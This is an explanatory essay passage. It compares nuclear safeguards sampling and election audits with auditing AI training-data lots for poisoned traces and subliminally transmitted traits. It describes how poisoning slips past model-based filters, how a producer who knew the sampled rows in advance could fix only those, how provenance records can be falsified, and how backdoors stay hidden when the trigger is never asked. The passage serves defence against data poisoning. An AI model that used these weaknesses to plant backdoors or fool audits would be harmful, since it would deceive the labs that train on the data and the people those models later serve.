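Nuclear inspectors already assume that the countries they inspect may be hiding something. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries have not diverted nuclear material from their declared stocks. According to *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021), the agency's main measure is usually the chance of finding at least one defective item if someone has diverted one "significant quantity". This is roughly the amount needed for a nuclear weapon, which for plutonium is 8 kg. The inspectors thus start from the smallest harmful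 amount and work out how many items it would affect.

Suppose $D$ of $N$ items are defective and an inspector checks $n$ of them. Each defective item has a chance of $1 - n/N$ of staying outside the sample, so the chance of missing all of them is about $(1 - n/N)^D$. Setting this equal to the accepted risk $\beta$ gives

$$n = N\left(1 - \beta^{1/D}\right).$$

*Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* shows that the exact sample size is at most three items smaller than the approximate one in all cases relevant to safeguards. For 250 planted traces in a million and a 5% risk of missing them all, the approximate formula gives the same 12,000 checks as before.

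The opponent can choose how to spread the defects. In a store of 500 containers, each holding 2 kg of plutonium, someone could take 8 kg by emptying four containers. Inspectors would then need to check 264 containers for a 95% chance of finding an empty one. Someone could also take 8 kg by removing a tenth of the contents of 40 containers. Inspectors would then need to check only 37, but with instruments precise enough to detect a missing tenth. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* models an operator who empties as few containers as possible, while Bevill and colleagues describe calculations that cover the whole range, from emptying a few containers to taking a little from many. Inspectors can combine quick measurements of many containers with precise measurements of a few.

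Filtering every trace in a lot with a judge and having experts check a sample follows the same principle. But the safeguards method depends on a harmful amount of plutonium that is set by physics, and on instruments good enough to detect missing plutonium. A lab may lack equivalents of both, because the harmful number of traces varies with the behaviour and the model, and no measurement of a single trace reveals a subliminal trait.

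Risk-limiting election audits, which Colorado has used statewide since 2017, also start from the smallest number of errors that would matter. If a candidate wins by 10,000 votes out of a million, the result can be wrong only if the machines misread at least 5,000 ballots, because moving one vote from the loser to the winner changes the margin by two. By the safeguards formula, if about 600 randomly drawn paper ballots all match the machine records, auditors can rule out that many errors with 95% confidence. If some do not match, the auditors draw more, and if the evidence stays too weak they count every ballot by hand. The "risk limit" is the largest chance that the audit leaves a wrong result uncorrected.

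Election auditors choose the sample, often by rolling dice in public, only after officials have finalized the machine records. A recipient of traces should follow the same order. The producer first delivers the complete lot, or a cryptographic hash of it (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file), and the recipient then draws the row numbers. A producer who knew the row numbers beforehand would need to correct only the 390 sampled traces. Drawing the sample late prevents this, but it doesn't raise the 9% chance of finding any of 250 planted traces.

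Since a lab can't feasibly check every item by hand, it would probably have to discard a suspicious lot, or at least everything from the suspicious source.

### Searching the lot and testing the trained model

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare traces if the lab knows what to look for. Suppose a program searches the whole lot for signs of cheating or planted text, and flags half of 250 planted traces and 1% of the rest. About one flagged trace in 80 is then planted, so an expert who checks 240 flagged traces at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one planted trace. Without the search, the same chance would require 12,000 checks. The lab must keep these results separate from the random sample's.

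The saving disappears when a search flags bad traces no more often than good ones. This happened when Draganov and colleagues used a model as one of their filters. They told it how the poisoning worked and what it was meant to achieve, but it flagged less than 6% of the poisoned answers, about the same rate as for clean data. None of the eleven data-level defences they tried, including rewriting every answer, reliably stopped the poisoning's effect.

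Draganov and colleagues recommend adding provenance records and tests of the trained model. A provenance record lists which model wrote each trace, from which prompt and source, and which verifier passed it. A lab can use it to avoid a teacher built on the same model as the student, and to remove everything from a source later found to be bad. The record should cover judges too, because *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge's traits can reach a student through its scores alone. But the producer writes these records and could falsify them, and even an accurate record does not show whether a teacher has an unwanted trait.

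Testing the trained model can reveal harm that no single trace shows. When Draganov and colleagues questioned models directly about their preferences, a judge flagged a problem in every evaluation of the openly biased models, but also in 30% of those of the clean model. Direct questioning did much worse on models with a backdoor. Ordinary capability tests are even less informative. After initial training, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests, while the clean model averaged 58.3%.

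Subliminal learning might help with detection. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), students trained on a teacher's output often disclosed the teacher's hidden habit when questioned, at a similar rate even when the training data contained no visible example of it. The gains were smaller for some students and teachers. A recipient could therefore train a small student on a suspicious lot and question that student before using the lot for a larger model. Given Clarke and colleagues' results, the recipient should also train a second student on the lot mixed with the lab's other data. Even then, a backdoor will stay hidden if none of the questions contains its trigger.
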